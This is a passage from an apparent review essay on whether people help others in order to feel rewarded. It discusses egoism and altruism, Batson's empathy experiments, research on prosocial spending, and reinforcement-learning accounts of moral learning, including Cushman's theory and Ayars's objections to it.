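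If one circuit handles both social and non-social rewards, equally attractive rewards of either kind should produce the same fine pattern of activity in it, and only its connections with other regions should change. If each kind has its own circuit, the fine patterns should differ. Ruff and Fehr found that few studies had compared the two kinds of reward directly. In one that did, gambling winnings and other people's praise of a participant's personality both activated the ventral striatum, but each also activated points that the other did not. This could mean that the circuits are separate, or only that participants did not value the money and the praise equally.

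A common currency would help explain how people weigh a friend's needs against their own money, since choosing between them requires some way to compare the two. It might also explain why payment sometimes discourages voluntary helping, if payment and the satisfaction of helping compete within the same circuit. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn raise this possibility but regard it as speculation that needs its own experiment.

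Neither theory settles where the value of helping comes from. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn list several possible sources of satisfaction in giving, including sharing another person's pleasure, relief from concern about someone's suffering, living up to a moral code, and reinforcement learned from parents. An adult whose ventral striatum responds to a donation might have been born to enjoy other people's good fortune, might have learned to enjoy it after years of praise, or might value the gift because of an argument about poverty. Brain scans of adults giving money could look identical in all three cases, so they cannot be used to choose between the external reinforcement, inborn reward, and teaching and reasoning accounts.

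## Do people help in order to feel good?

A reward can accompany a gift without being what the giver was after. So even if the brain activity that researchers see when people give does reflect reward, it doesn't establish that people give to get the reward, or that generosity is a roundabout kind of self-interest.

### Three roles for reward

A woman gives $20 to a food bank and feels pleased. She may have given in order to feel good, in which case she would have bought a cinema ticket instead if she had expected more pleasure from it. Reward may also have worked as a teaching signal. Praise or pleasure after earlier gifts strengthened her concern for hungry people, and she now acts on that concern without thinking about how she will feel. Or she may simply be pleased because she wanted people to eat and now they will, much as she would be pleased to hear that a friend had recovered.

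The pleasure a person gets from giving today may also make her more likely to give tomorrow. But her motive is selfish only if she gives in order to feel that pleasure.

The imaging evidence fits all three roles. If reward regions respond more when people give than when they keep the money, the givers may be looking forward to a pleasant feeling, drawing on a value they learned from past gifts, or registering that the charity is getting what they want it to have. The correlations don't settle the question either, because people who respond strongly and give a lot may want the feeling more, have learned to value giving more, or care more about others. A scan records only what happened when someone gave, and to tell whether the feeling was the goal, we need to know what the person would have done without the prospect of it.

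Mukherjee (2013), in *Concerns with attempts by neuroeconomics to answer the philosophical question*, attributes part of the confusion to the word "utility", which economists use both for whatever guides a choice and for the pleasure a person experiences. Evidence that a donor felt pleasure does not by itself show that pleasure guided the donation.

### Egoism and Butler's reply

Psychological egoism is the view that everything people do is ultimately for their own benefit. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good". Hedonism, the version most relevant here, holds that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain.

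The claim depends on the word "ultimately". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* illustrates the word with a desire for coffee. Someone who wants an espresso, and believes the best one is on Main Street, comes to want to go to Main Street. This second desire is instrumental, because it exists only to serve the first. Desires that serve no further desire are ultimate. Egoists accept that people want others to do well, but think this desire is always instrumental. Defenders of altruism think it is sometimes ultimate. Both could be wrong, because people might help out of an ultimate desire to do their duty, which is a desire for neither their own benefit nor someone else's.

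Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, published the classic reply to hedonism in the 1720s. Butler argued that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food but not for stones. By the same reasoning, a stranger's recovery can please only someone who already wanted the stranger to recover. The pleasure depends on that desire, so the person can't have wanted the recovery for the sake of the pleasure.

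Butler's argument doesn't refute hedonism. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that although the pleasure comes after the desire, an expectation of pleasure may come before the desire and produce it. Someone might hear from a trusted friend that volunteering feels wonderful, come to want to volunteer for that reason, and then enjoy it. *Butler's Stone* (Tilley, 2018) examines this objection in detail. Butler's premise also has exceptions. A cool breeze can please people who hadn't wanted one, and perhaps a stranger's smile can too.

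Tilley argues that part of Butler's argument is still useful. If Butler is right that some pleasures occur because a desire has been fulfilled, the fulfilment explains those pleasures, whatever motive lay behind the desire. They would then not support the common inference that, since we normally feel pleased when we get what we want, pleasure is probably all we ultimately want. The same applies to brain scans. If people care about a charity, we should expect their brains to show a reward response when it gains, so finding that response is no evidence for egoism.

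In 1998 Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson offered an evolutionary argument against hedonism. *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) sets it out. Natural selection could have made parents care for their children by giving them an ultimate desire for the children's welfare. Alternatively, it could have made parents want only pleasure and made childcare pleasant. The second design fails whenever a parent stops believing that childcare will be pleasant. The first doesn't depend on that belief and should use no more energy, so it is more likely to have evolved.

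The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that the hedonistic parent would be just as reliable if no evidence could change the parent's belief that childcare brings pleasure. Garson answers that this design still has an extra part that could fail. That is true, but it supports altruism only weakly, because evolution often produces designs that are not the best available.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

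The psychologist Daniel Batson looked for situations in which egoists and altruists would behave differently. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) defend the hypothesis that empathy, by which they mean feelings such as sympathy and tenderness for a person in need, produces an ultimate desire for that person's welfare. A hedonist can answer that people help to end their own discomfort at seeing suffering. If so, walking away should relieve that discomfort as well as helping does.

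In an experiment published by Batson and colleagues in 1981, students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. The broadcast was a videotape, and Elaine was acting. She said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked whether the participant would take her place. Some participants would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, while others were free to go. To vary empathy, the researchers showed participants a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to their own or very different.

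Among participants who thought Elaine was unlike them, 64 per cent took her place when refusing meant watching more shocks, but only 18 per cent did so when they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, 82 per cent took her place when they had to keep watching and 91 per cent when they could leave. The chance to escape therefore made a large difference to people with little empathy and no detectable difference to people with more. Each group had only 11 members, but the same pattern appeared in further experiments with another kind of need and another way of escaping. However, when the researchers described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", even empathic participants helped less if they could leave. This is compatible with altruism, since a desire for someone's welfare may be sincere and still be weaker than fear of pain.

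Egoists reasonably replied that someone who feels for Elaine may expect to go on thinking about her after leaving, so that only helping would bring relief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants expected to put the victim out of their minds. Participants who felt more empathy still helped more, even when they expected to forget the victim. This is strong evidence that relief was not the goal, because these participants believed they could get it without helping.

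Fear of disapproval is another possible selfish motive. In a 1986 experiment, participants read notes from a lonely student called Janet and could then offer her their time. For half of them, sealed envelopes and anonymous forms ensured that nobody would find out if they refused. Participants who had been asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than the others, whether or not anyone would know. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that such secrecy would not reassure someone who believes that God is watching and punishes the uncaring. No one has systematically tested whether fear of divine punishment explains this kind of helping.

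Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised a more radical objection in 1997. They proposed that people help when they feel at one with the person in need, which would make helping that person a way of helping themselves. Participants showed how close they felt by choosing among pairs of circles with different amounts of overlap, and by rating how far they would use the word "we". But choosing circles that overlap a lot is weak evidence that someone has lost track of which person is about to receive the shock. Batson's group also repeated the research with a modified method and found that empathy did contribute to helping.

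The escape experiments can't rule out warm glow as a motive. Leaving the room may bring relief but not the satisfaction of having helped, so someone who wanted that satisfaction would help even when leaving was easy. Batson's group tested other selfish motives in separate experiments, and the results went against each of them, though some researchers remain unconvinced. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, describes Sober and Wilson's worry that egoists can always invent another psychological benefit to explain the latest result. Egoists can do this, but each added benefit makes their theory harder to test without making it more likely to be true.

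Many of these experiments were small. In 2018, a preregistered online study of 680 people, with methods and predictions fixed in advance, confirmed that empathy is associated with helping but did not establish why. Empathic people might be following a norm that one should help those in distress, and the Stanford Encyclopedia says that defenders of altruism have not begun to rule this out. The experiments make some popular forms of egoism implausible, but they give weaker support to the claim that people help purely for another's sake.

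### Does giving make people happier?

In 2008 Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton reported an experiment in which they gave 46 people a small sum of money and randomly assigned each to spend it on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent it on someone else were happier at the end of the day. Kim, Adams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 133 people in *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* (2022). They found no significant difference between the groups when they used the same analysis as the 2008 study, but they did find one when they used a more direct measure of happiness.

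Aknin, Dunn and colleagues ran much larger preregistered tests of their own in *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020). In the first, 712 students bought something either for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for a stranger felt happier. In the second, 1,950 adults recalled spending money on themselves or on someone else, and the two groups were equally happy. The researchers suspected that participants had not engaged with the task, so they revised it and repeated the test with 5,199 people. This time, those who recalled spending on someone else were slightly happier.

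*The Emotional Rewards of Prosocial Spending Are Robust and Replicable*, a 2022 review by Aknin, Dunn and others of all 15 published preregistered experiments, concludes that the benefit is real, though it calls the evidence somewhat mixed. Outside the laboratory, a large survey, *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age, gender, or income?*, found that people who spent more on others were slightly happier, with an effect size (d) of 0.21. If two groups differed by that much, a random member of the happier group would be happier than a random member of the other about 56 per cent of the time. The effect of spending itself may be even smaller, because generous spenders may differ from other people in many ways.

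So giving probably does make people a little happier, at least for a while. But they can only give for the sake of that happiness if they expect it. When Dunn, Aknin and Norton asked a separate group of students in 2008, most predicted that spending the money on themselves would make them happier than spending it on someone else. This is some evidence against the idea that happiness is the usual goal of giving, though people may expect something different when they face an actual person in need.

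The circumstances in which giving brings happiness also fit Butler's view. According to the 2022 review, the benefit is more likely when people have some choice about giving and understand how their gift makes a difference. *When Do Good Deeds Lead to Good Feelings?* describes an experiment in which everyone played the same simple computer game, but only some players knew that playing would benefit others. Those players felt better and found the game more meaningful. The extra pleasure came from knowing that others would benefit, as we would expect if the players already wanted others to do well. A learned association between helping and approval could produce the same result.

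### Empathy, reward and donations

If people give to obtain a reward, those who get more reward from a charity's gains should donate more. Spaans, Peters and Crone (2018), in *Neural reward-related reactions to monetary gains for self and charity*, tested this with 31 people aged 21 to 24. Each participant chose a charity, then lay in a scanner and repeatedly picked one of two curtains on a screen. The chosen curtain could hide up to €4 for the participant, up to €4 for the charity, an equal split between them, or nothing. The outcomes were random, and the charity's winnings cost the participant nothing.

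The ventral striatum responded when participants won money, whether or not the charity won too. When only the charity won, the ventral striatum's average response was no higher than when nobody won. Yet participants rated the two kinds of win as almost equally enjoyable, at 6.13 out of 7 for €4 of their own and 6.00 for €4 to the charity. Spaans and colleagues suggest that participants may have exaggerated their pleasure in the charity's gains to look good. The ventral striatum's response may also be a poor measure of that pleasure.

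Participants varied widely around this average. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about empathic concern had a stronger striatal response to the charity's gains (a correlation of 0.44). After the scan, each participant anonymously divided 600 coins, worth real money, between themselves and the charity. They gave away 280 on average. More empathic participants gave more (a correlation of 0.54), but donations did not correlate significantly with the striatal response.

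The charity-gain study was too small to settle whether people donate to get the reward. Concern for others correlated with both donations and the reward people got from a charity's good fortune, but that reward did not predict donations, which seems to count against reward as a motive. However, if concern produced the striatal response and the donations separately, we would expect the two to correlate at only about 0.44 × 0.54 = 0.24. With 31 people, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the study would usually miss one of 0.24 and could easily miss a somewhat stronger one. Harbaugh's food-bank experiment supports reward as a motive, since the women with stronger responses gave more.

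### Wanting a reward and learning from it

Garson separates two claims that people tend to conflate under the word "hedonism". The first is that people ultimately want only pleasure. The second is that people may ultimately want anything, including a stranger's welfare, but that a desire lasts only if they get pleasure from fulfilling it or from imagining it fulfilled. Garson rejects the first claim and accepts the second.

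An experiment by the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson makes it plausible that a feeling can change a desire without being its object. Rats drank sugar water, and hours later the experimenters made them nauseous. When the rats next had the chance, they still went for the sugar water. They stopped wanting it only after they had tasted it again and felt sick. Garson concedes that a hedonist could also explain this, perhaps by saying that the rats expected pleasure and were disappointed. The experiment therefore doesn't disprove hedonism. It also doesn't show that pleasure causes the learning. Dopamine might cause both the pleasure and the learning, in which case desires would depend on reward but not on how it feels.

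If donors knowingly took a pill that removed all the pleasure of giving, those whose goal was the pleasure would stop giving immediately. Those who had learned to care about the hungry through past reward would carry on, because they want the hungry to eat and the pill doesn't change that. If Garson is right, their concern would eventually fade without the reward. People's concern for others can therefore depend on reward even when they don't help in order to get it.

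Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argue that a desire learned through reward is still slightly selfish, since it exists only because it benefited the person who has it. They nevertheless count it as a form of altruism. Their point concerns the desire's history, whereas egoism is a claim about what people want now. For example, someone who first practised the piano for pocket money may now play for love of the music. Some helping may not involve a desire at all. Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett suggest that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping was rewarded in the past, even when they expect no reward.

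Evidence against egoism is therefore not evidence against the idea that people learn to care through reinforcement. Batson's participants may have wanted to spare Elaine for her own sake, even if they had learned to care about people like her through years of approval and affection.

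## Do people learn moral conduct from the outcomes of their actions?

If people come to care about others through reinforcement, researchers should be able to observe some of that learning. They can't observe it in the giving games described so far, because participants know from the start what each choice will do. In learning experiments, participants have to find out by trial and error which actions help or hurt someone.

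### Learning to win rewards for someone else

The standard task is the two-picture game described earlier, played with one symbol that wins points 75 per cent of the time and another that wins 25 per cent of the time. *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning whilst learning to help others* describes a version in which participants choose between the same two symbols for 16 trials and then start again with a new pair. In a third of the blocks the points earn the participant extra money, in a third they earn money for another participant, and in the rest they earn nothing for anyone. The no-one condition matters because many people like to get a game right, so someone who learns as well for no one as for a stranger may have no interest in the stranger.

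Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, scanned people during this task. Participants learned to win rewards for another person, but more slowly than for themselves. Activity at the back of the sgACC followed prediction errors only when participants played for the other person. More empathic participants learned faster for the other person, and their sgACC responses were more specific to that condition.

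Participants became more likely to repeat choices that had benefited somebody else, which is evidence the studies of giving lacked. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) also seems to contribute to this learning, since *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* reports that patients with vmPFC damage did worse when playing for another person than when playing for no one.

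### How the two-step task works

Model-free and model-based learners can draw different lessons from the same outcome. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues give an example in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*. You tell a friend honestly that their outfit is out of style. Before replying, they read an unpleasant text message and look upset. A model-free learner becomes less inclined to be honest next time, because a bad result followed honesty. A model-based learner realises that the message probably upset the friend, and continues to be honest.

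The two-step task recreates this sort of accident in the laboratory. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) used a version in which participants tried to avoid electric shocks. Participants first chose between two pictures, A and B. Picture A led to a blue zone about 70 per cent of the time and to a yellow zone otherwise, and picture B did the reverse. Inside the zone, participants chose between two more pictures and then found out whether a shock would follow. The chance of a shock drifted during the experiment, so they had to keep learning.

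Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in the yellow zone by an unlikely transition, and gets a shock. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the choice inside the zone, score a shock as 0 and no shock as 1, start every value at 0.5, and use a learning rate of 0.2. The model-free learner lowers the value of A to 0.5 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.4. B is still worth 0.5, so this learner switches to B.

The model-based learner blames the yellow zone, whose value falls to 0.4, and works out the value of each picture from where it usually leads:

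A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43

This learner chooses A again, because B would probably lead back to the yellow zone. If the unlikely transition had ended without a shock, the model-free learner would have repeated A and the model-based learner would have switched to B. After a likely transition, both learners make the same choice. Researchers can therefore use a person's choices after unlikely transitions to estimate how much that person relies on each kind of learning.

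### Sparing other people pain

Lockwood and colleagues analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people, who played some blocks to spare themselves shocks and others to spare a stranger. The shocks were real, though each person received only a tenth of those that had accumulated. Participants used both model-free and model-based learning, as people usually do in this task, but they were more model-free when playing for the stranger. On a scale from 0 (entirely model-free) to 1 (entirely model-based), they averaged 0.55 for themselves and 0.45 for the stranger.

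Almost all of the difference came from trials that followed a shock. After hurting the stranger, participants were more likely to abandon their first choice, even if an unlikely transition had caused the shock. After sparing the stranger, they behaved much as they did when choosing for themselves. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people learn to avoid harmful actions automatically, because hurting others has such serious social consequences that a quick habit works better than a calculation.

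Another possible explanation is that model-based learning takes effort and people make less effort for strangers. The data count against this, though Lockwood and colleagues don't regard it as ruled out. Participants took just as long over choices for the stranger as for themselves, rated the stranger's shocks as just as unpleasant as their own, and accumulated no more shocks for the stranger. Reduced effort should also have affected their choices after safe outcomes, not only after shocks. People who have just hurt someone may also recoil from whatever they did without having stored a lower value for it. That would look like model-free learning in this task, and Lockwood and colleagues accept that their participants may have been using something slightly more complicated than pure model-free learning.

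The scans again implicated the sgACC, which was more active when participants stuck with a choice that had spared the stranger than when they abandoned it. Activity in the ventral striatum tracked prediction errors about shocks in the same way regardless of who would receive them.

Other studies have also found differences between choosing for oneself and choosing for others, but not always the same differences. Lockwood and colleagues' main analysis showed more model-free choice for the stranger and no less model-based choice. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* instead reports a drop in model-based choice, which varied with how prosocial the participant was. In *Proselfs depend more on model-based than model-free learning*, 184 students did a similar task in which nobody else had anything at stake. The more self-interested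 students relied more on model-based learning, and the more prosocial ones on model-free learning. This correlation doesn't show that either kind of learning affects how prosocial people are.

### Moral prohibitions as stored values

The shock experiment bears on a theory that the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed in 2013, the same year that Molly Crockett proposed a similar one. Ayars (2016) explains and criticises Cushman's version in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*. The theory is meant to explain why people make apparently inconsistent judgements about two imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can flip a switch that diverts the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path.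 Most people approve of flipping the switch, but about 90 per cent condemn pushing the man, although both actions sacrifice one person to save five.

According to Cushman, people evaluate pushing someone off the footbridge and flipping the switch in two ways at once. In model-based thinking, they compare the expected outcomes, and one death is better than five in both cases. In model-free thinking, they look up a stored value for the action itself. Pushing people has usually ended badly, with a crying victim or a telling-off, so it has a strongly negative value. Flipping switches has no such history. The two kinds of thinking therefore conflict on the footbridge but not at the switch. On this view, people learn an intuitive prohibition from many past outcomes, and it can persist in a case where the action would do more good than harm.

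A stored value can outlast the outcome that created it. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food will keep pressing when full if brain damage prevents model-based control. Something similar may happen when people only pretend to do harm. Cushman and colleagues asked participants to smack a baby doll against a table or point a fake gun at an experimenter. The participants' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, although they knew no one would get hurt. The reaction was stronger in people who performed the actions than in those who watched. If the reaction had come from imagining an injured baby, watching should have been just as unpleasant.

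Few people have ever pushed anyone off a bridge, so the theory works only if people can also acquire stored values by watching others, in life or in films. Ayars calls the evidence for this tentative, because the brain's prediction-error signals are weaker when people watch someone else's outcomes, and some studies don't find them at all.

Lockwood and colleagues found some support for the theory that moral prohibitions are stored action values. Participants who more firmly rejected harming one person to help several also tended to be more model-free when sparing the stranger shocks (a correlation of 0.37). Another result fits the theory less well. Participants judged the wrongness of 23 harmful acts, which differed in how much suffering they would cause and how unpleasant they would feel to perform. Several measures of model-free learning went with greater attention to the victim's suffering,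 whereas the theory predicts that model-free learners would be guided more by how the act feels. Lockwood and colleagues point out that model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes, which may explain the result. But this responsiveness also means that being model-free in a game about shocks may have little to do with holding fast to a moral rule. All these analyses were exploratory, and the sample was small.

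### Ayars's objections

Ayars argues that disliking an action is different from thinking it wrong. If an armed robber burst into the café where Sam goes every morning and threatened to shoot the customers, the prediction error would be enormous, and Sam might never want to enter a café again. But Sam wouldn't think that other people were doing wrong by drinking coffee there. The participants who smacked the doll presumably didn't think they had done wrong either. So a moral judgement must involve more than a negative stored value.

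Cushman's defenders could respond that a moral judgement needs both an aversion and a rule. On this view, people condemn the push because they recognise that it breaks a rule against deliberately harming others, and the stored aversion makes the breach feel serious. Ayars finds this plausible, and it preserves a role for reinforcement. But Cushman's defenders would then have to explain where the rule came from, and much of the theory's appeal was that it seemed not to need rules.

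Ayars also doubts that people's judgements follow their histories of reward and punishment as the theory requires. Children as young as three condemn pushing the man. Boys use and watch more violence than girls do, so if more experience of force produced a stronger aversion, Ayars would expect men to be less willing than women to sacrifice one person for several. Among 8,778 people who judged such dilemmas online, men were more willing, though only slightly. Judgements also hardly vary between cultures or levels of education. People object just as much to pushing the man with a long pole, although almost nobody has a history of bad experiences with poles.

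A possible reply is that children need very little experience to form the prohibition, so nearly all of them have had enough. The update rule makes this plausible. With a learning rate of 0.2 and an outcome of −1 each time, the value of pushing falls to −0.67 after five bad experiences, −0.89 after ten and −0.99 after twenty. More experience then makes almost no difference, so children with very different amounts of it could end up with nearly the same aversion. But this holds only if pushing nearly always turns out badly. A child who sometimes gets the toy by pushing should grow up with a weaker prohibition. Comparing children who have gained from using force with children who haven't would therefore be a fairer test of the theory than comparing men with women.

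The pole case is easier to explain if the stored value belongs to "pushing a person" or "harming a person", by whatever means. Cushman allows values to attach to abstract descriptions like these, but defenders can then pick whichever description fits the judgement they need to explain.

Ayars's last objection is that learning from outcomes doesn't explain why people think it worse to harm someone as a means to an end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. For example, bombing civilians to terrorise a country seems worse than bombing a weapons factory in the knowledge that the same number of civilians will die. Cushman explains this by saying that we store values for goals as well as for physical actions, and that the goal "harm a person" has led to bad outcomes in the past, while "divert a train" hasn't. But diverting the train also harms a person, as everyone who considers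 the case knows. For Cushman's explanation to work, people would need to have had worse experiences after intending harm than after merely foreseeing it. The victim suffers just as much either way. Parents may punish deliberate harm more, but they rarely excuse a child who knocks everything off a shelf to reach one toy, even if the child only meant to get the toy.

In experiments that Cushman and Adam Morris published in 2015, participants picked a number, and two of the numbers, 1 and 3, usually led to a blue screen. Occasionally, choosing 1 led by chance to a different screen and a large reward. Participants then became more likely to choose 3, as if the reward had reinforced the goal of reaching the blue screen and not just the choice of 1. This shows that people can form habits more abstract than pressing a particular button. However, as Ayars points out, participants both aimed for the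 blue screen and foresaw it, so the experiments can't show that people store separate values for intended and foreseen outcomes.

### Removing the outcome

Ayars's objections mostly concern opinions about imaginary cases. A more direct way to look for stored values is to change the outcome and see whether people keep making the same choice, as the rats did with the lever. Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023) did this in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, using a choice between money and another person's pain. Choosing one symbol usually earned the participant more money and gave the other person a painful shock. Choosing the other usually earned less and gave a shock too weak to hurt. Participants saw the person's facial reactions in pre-recorded videos.

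Of the 79 people who did the experiment online, 29 came to favour the considerate symbol, 24 favoured the lucrative one, and 26 showed no clear preference. After ten trials, the researchers sometimes announced that there would be no more money, or no more shocks. The next choice mattered most, because participants had not yet seen any outcome under the new rules. Someone who had stored a single value for each symbol, combining money and pain, could not have adjusted it and should have chosen as before.

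Participants with a clear preference adjusted at once when the researchers removed the outcome they cared about more. They chose their favourite symbol about half the time, down from about 80 per cent. Removing the other outcome did not change their choices. So they had kept track of money and pain separately and knew which symbol led to which. They didn't switch entirely to the other symbol, apparently because they had learned less about the outcome they cared less about.

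This is evidence against the idea that moral learning in general consists of attaching a good or bad value to an action and forgetting why. It is weaker evidence against Cushman's theory, which is about values that build up over years, because ten trials may be too few to form a habit.

### Learning which moral strategy works

Reinforcement might also shape a person's general approach to moral problems, rather than particular acts. Some people mostly follow rules, such as not lying, while others mostly weigh costs and benefits. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) tested whether experience could move people from one approach to the other. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants each made 13 choices in realistic dilemmas where a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning favoured the other.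 They saw the consequences of each decision before facing the next dilemma.

People moved towards whichever approach had produced better consequences. Maier and colleagues used computational models to show that many participants were learning about the two approaches in general, rather than only about particular actions in the varied dilemmas. The change also carried over to decisions about donating real money and to participants' moral convictions outside the experiment.

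The 13 made-up outcomes affected what people did with real money, which suggests that people disagree about morality partly because they have seen different things work. It is less clear whether this kind of learning is reinforcement. Suppose you give something up to keep a promise, and it turns out well. The good result might strengthen your tendency to keep promises, as food strengthens a rat's tendency to press a lever. Or it might be evidence that promises are a better guide than you had thought, in which case you have changed your mind for a reason.

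Tahmasebi and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in 2025 by turning the two-step task into a moral dilemma. Participants imagined working for a railway. A runaway wagon full of explosives and dangerous germs was approaching a junction, and they had to send it left or right. The left track led to a reservoir, where an explosion would give about 100 people a disease that kills 2 per cent of those infected. The right track was closed, and a colleague working there might be killed. Moral rules favoured going left, because going right meant ignoring the closure sign and endangering a colleague. Cost-benefit reasoning favoured going right, because that put fewer lives at risk. On 30 per cent of trials, a computer fault sent the wagon the opposite way from the one chosen. The wagon might also do no harm on either track.

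The 130 participants faced this choice 125 times. They were slightly more likely to repeat a choice after a good outcome than after a bad one, which Tahmasebi and colleagues interpret as model-free learning. This tendency also depended on whether the computer had followed their choice, which they interpret as model-based learning. In a computational model that combined both kinds of learning, the average weight on model-based learning was 45 per cent.

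Outcomes had very little effect on participants' next choices. When the computer carried out their choice, participants repeated it 90 per cent of the time after a good outcome and 87 per cent after a bad one. When it did not, they repeated their choice 89 per cent of the time after either outcome. Most people evidently had a settled view about where the wagon should go, and a bad outcome seldom changed it.

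A simpler strategy would also produce this pattern. Participants might have learned a little from outcomes they had chosen and ignored outcomes caused by the fault because those weren't their doing. They would then respond to results only when the computer carried out their choice, as they did. The standard analysis would classify this as an even mixture of model-free and model-based learning, although participants would be using neither in its pure form. Tahmasebi and colleagues also caution that, because the dilemma was always the same, participants may have learned about pressing a key or choosing a track instead of about moral strategies.

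### Who decides that an outcome is good?

To fit their models, Tahmasebi and colleagues scored good outcomes as +1 and bad ones as −1, whichever track the wagon took. The death of one colleague therefore counted as much as 100 infections, which would be expected to kill two people. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and that future studies should measure how participants experience the outcomes. Even with such measurements, an outcome can reinforce a moral strategy only if the learner already regards it as good or bad, and that is a moral evaluation.

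In Fornari and colleagues' experiment, people drew opposite lessons from the same kind of experience. After seeing a face wince, some learned to avoid the symbol that caused it, while others learned that the symbol paid well. What they learned depended on how much weight they gave to money and to the other person's pain, and they seem to have had these preferences before the experiment. Among the 27 participants who did the experiment in a scanner, those who gave more weight to the other person's pain also donated more to reduce a victim's pain in a separate task.

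In the scans, activity in brain regions that respond to the sight of other people's pain tracked prediction errors about shocks regardless of the participant's priorities. In part of the vmPFC, the response was stronger in people who cared more about the shocks. So the people who chose the money may well have registered the pain but given it less weight. However, with 25 usable scans, the study could have missed weak or moderate differences in the pain regions.

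All these experiments therefore show people learning how to get outcomes they already value. A participant in the shock experiment learns that choosing picture A tends to hurt a stranger, but not that hurting strangers is bad. The external reinforcement account can still explain how the participant came to dislike hurting strangers. If a toddler hits another child, who cries, and an adult then scolds the toddler, temporal difference learning will pass some of the unpleasantness of the scolding back to the cries. After enough repetitions, the toddler will dislike the cries even when no adult is there. According to the inborn reward account, the distress of others is unpleasant from the start, so no scolding is needed. According to the teaching and reasoning account, the child comes to understand what the cries mean to the person crying. Adults who take part in these experiments have had decades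 in which any of this could have happened.

### Inferring moral rules from evidence

The philosopher Shaun Nichols has developed a version of the teaching and reasoning account that competes directly with Cushman's theory. According to *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), Nichols holds that children learn rules statistically, by watching what other people do and what happens next, and use this evidence to work out how far each rule extends. A child might work out what the word "dog" covers in the same way, from the animals that adults use it for.

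An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. A child is unsure whether the rule is "don't break other people's things" or the wider "don't break other people's things or let them get broken". Suppose the wider rule forbids twice as many kinds of conduct, and adults are equally likely to complain about any kind that the real rule forbids. The child hears three complaints, each about somebody breaking something. The chance of this is one if the narrow rule is the real one, but only ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, if the wider rule is. A child who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should now be about 89 per cent confident in the narrow one (1 / (1 + 1/8) ≈ 0.89).

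A child could infer the distinction between doing harm and allowing it from which cases adults complain about, without being rewarded or punished and without anyone explaining it. Children could learn to distinguish intended harm from side effects in the same way, even if intended harm had no worse consequences for them. Cushman's theory has the most trouble with this second distinction. Nichols and colleagues, including Ayars, have found that adults reason in roughly this way about unfamiliar rules. Participants inferred a rule about acting when all the examples of violations involved somebody acting, and a wider rule when the examples included letting something happen. A stored aversion from past punishment can't explain this, because participants had no history with the rules.

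The philosopher Peter Railton questions whether a quick intuition must be a stored value. He argues that intuitions can draw on a rich, largely unconscious model of other people and of how situations unfold. Someone who recoils at the footbridge case may sense that anyone willing to throw a bystander off a bridge would be dangerous to have around. This judgement would be fast and hard to put into words, as Cushman's theory requires, but it would be model-based.

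*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reports experiments that put a reinforced rule in conflict with a concern for outcomes. Participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save, with each group shown as small human figures inside the spots on the face of a die. In the first experiment, both groups always contained the same number of people, so there was no moral reason to prefer either. After each choice, the computer told some participants they were correct if they had picked the die with fewer spots, and told others they were correct if they had picked the die with more. A control group received no feedback. The participants who received feedback learned their assigned rule over 30 trials and kept following it for another 20 trials without feedback.

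In the second experiment, the groups in the final trials differed in size. Participants followed the rule when it favoured the larger group, but abandoned it to save more people when it favoured the smaller one. They had learned from the feedback which choice the experimenter would call correct, but they weren't willing to let more people die to make that choice. If reinforcement alone gave a rule moral force, we might have expected them to abandon it less readily.

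The rule was arbitrary, though, and 30 trials of "correct" on a screen are much weaker feedback than children get growing up. A parent's disapproval matters far more to a child, but a scolding is both unpleasant and informative, because it tells the child what the rule is. If children learn morality mainly by reinforcement, harsher scoldings should teach them more, at least up to a point, whereas if they learn it mainly by inference, a calm explanation of which cases the rule covers should help them more.

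## What do brain damage and loss of dopamine do to helping?

When people learned to win money for a stranger, activity in the sgACC followed their prediction errors. That doesn't show they needed the sgACC to learn. A speedometer follows a car's speed, but the car runs without one. To find out whether a brain region contributes to helping, researchers have to see what happens when that region stops working.

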